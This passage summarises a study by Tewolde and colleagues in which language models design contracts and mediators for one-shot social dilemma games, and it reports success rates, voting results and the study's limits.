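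Contracts met a stricter standard in two games, making cooperation at least weakly dominant in 94% of proposals for the public good game and 81% for the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles, but a contract attaches the same payment to an action regardless of who takes it. Claude's contracts succeeded in this game 83% of the time, and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

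A group needs only one good proposal if its members can recognize it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public good game and contracts in the trust game. Once a contract won the vote, all the players signed it even more often. Mediation in the public good game therefore had problems before players decided whether to delegate, because the proposals were worse and players agreed on them less often.

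### Limits of the comparison

All four dilemmas are small games with payoffs stated in the prompt, and the players play them once under mediation or contracts. The mediator and the contract worked perfectly by design, so the experiments did not test whether agents would trust an operator or whether anyone could enforce the payments.

Three repetitions per match-up are too few to support conclusions about particular pairs of models, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on the aggregated results. The selection results depend on which six models started in the population. They show which of these models would spread, but not what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit a mechanism. The researchers leave two topics to future work: agents built or fine-tuned for such games, and dilemmas that unfold over many steps.

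The instruction to maximize one's own points makes the dilemmas genuine, but a model acting for a real user may have broader instructions, such as to be fair or to protect a business relationship. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the individual scores are dated. The failures to delegate came mainly from the two weakest models and may be rarer in newer ones.

According to Tewolde and colleagues, nobody had tested mediation with language models before, but experiments with contracts between such models began in 2023. Their ranking of the two mechanisms is therefore based on a single study, and particularly on one game.
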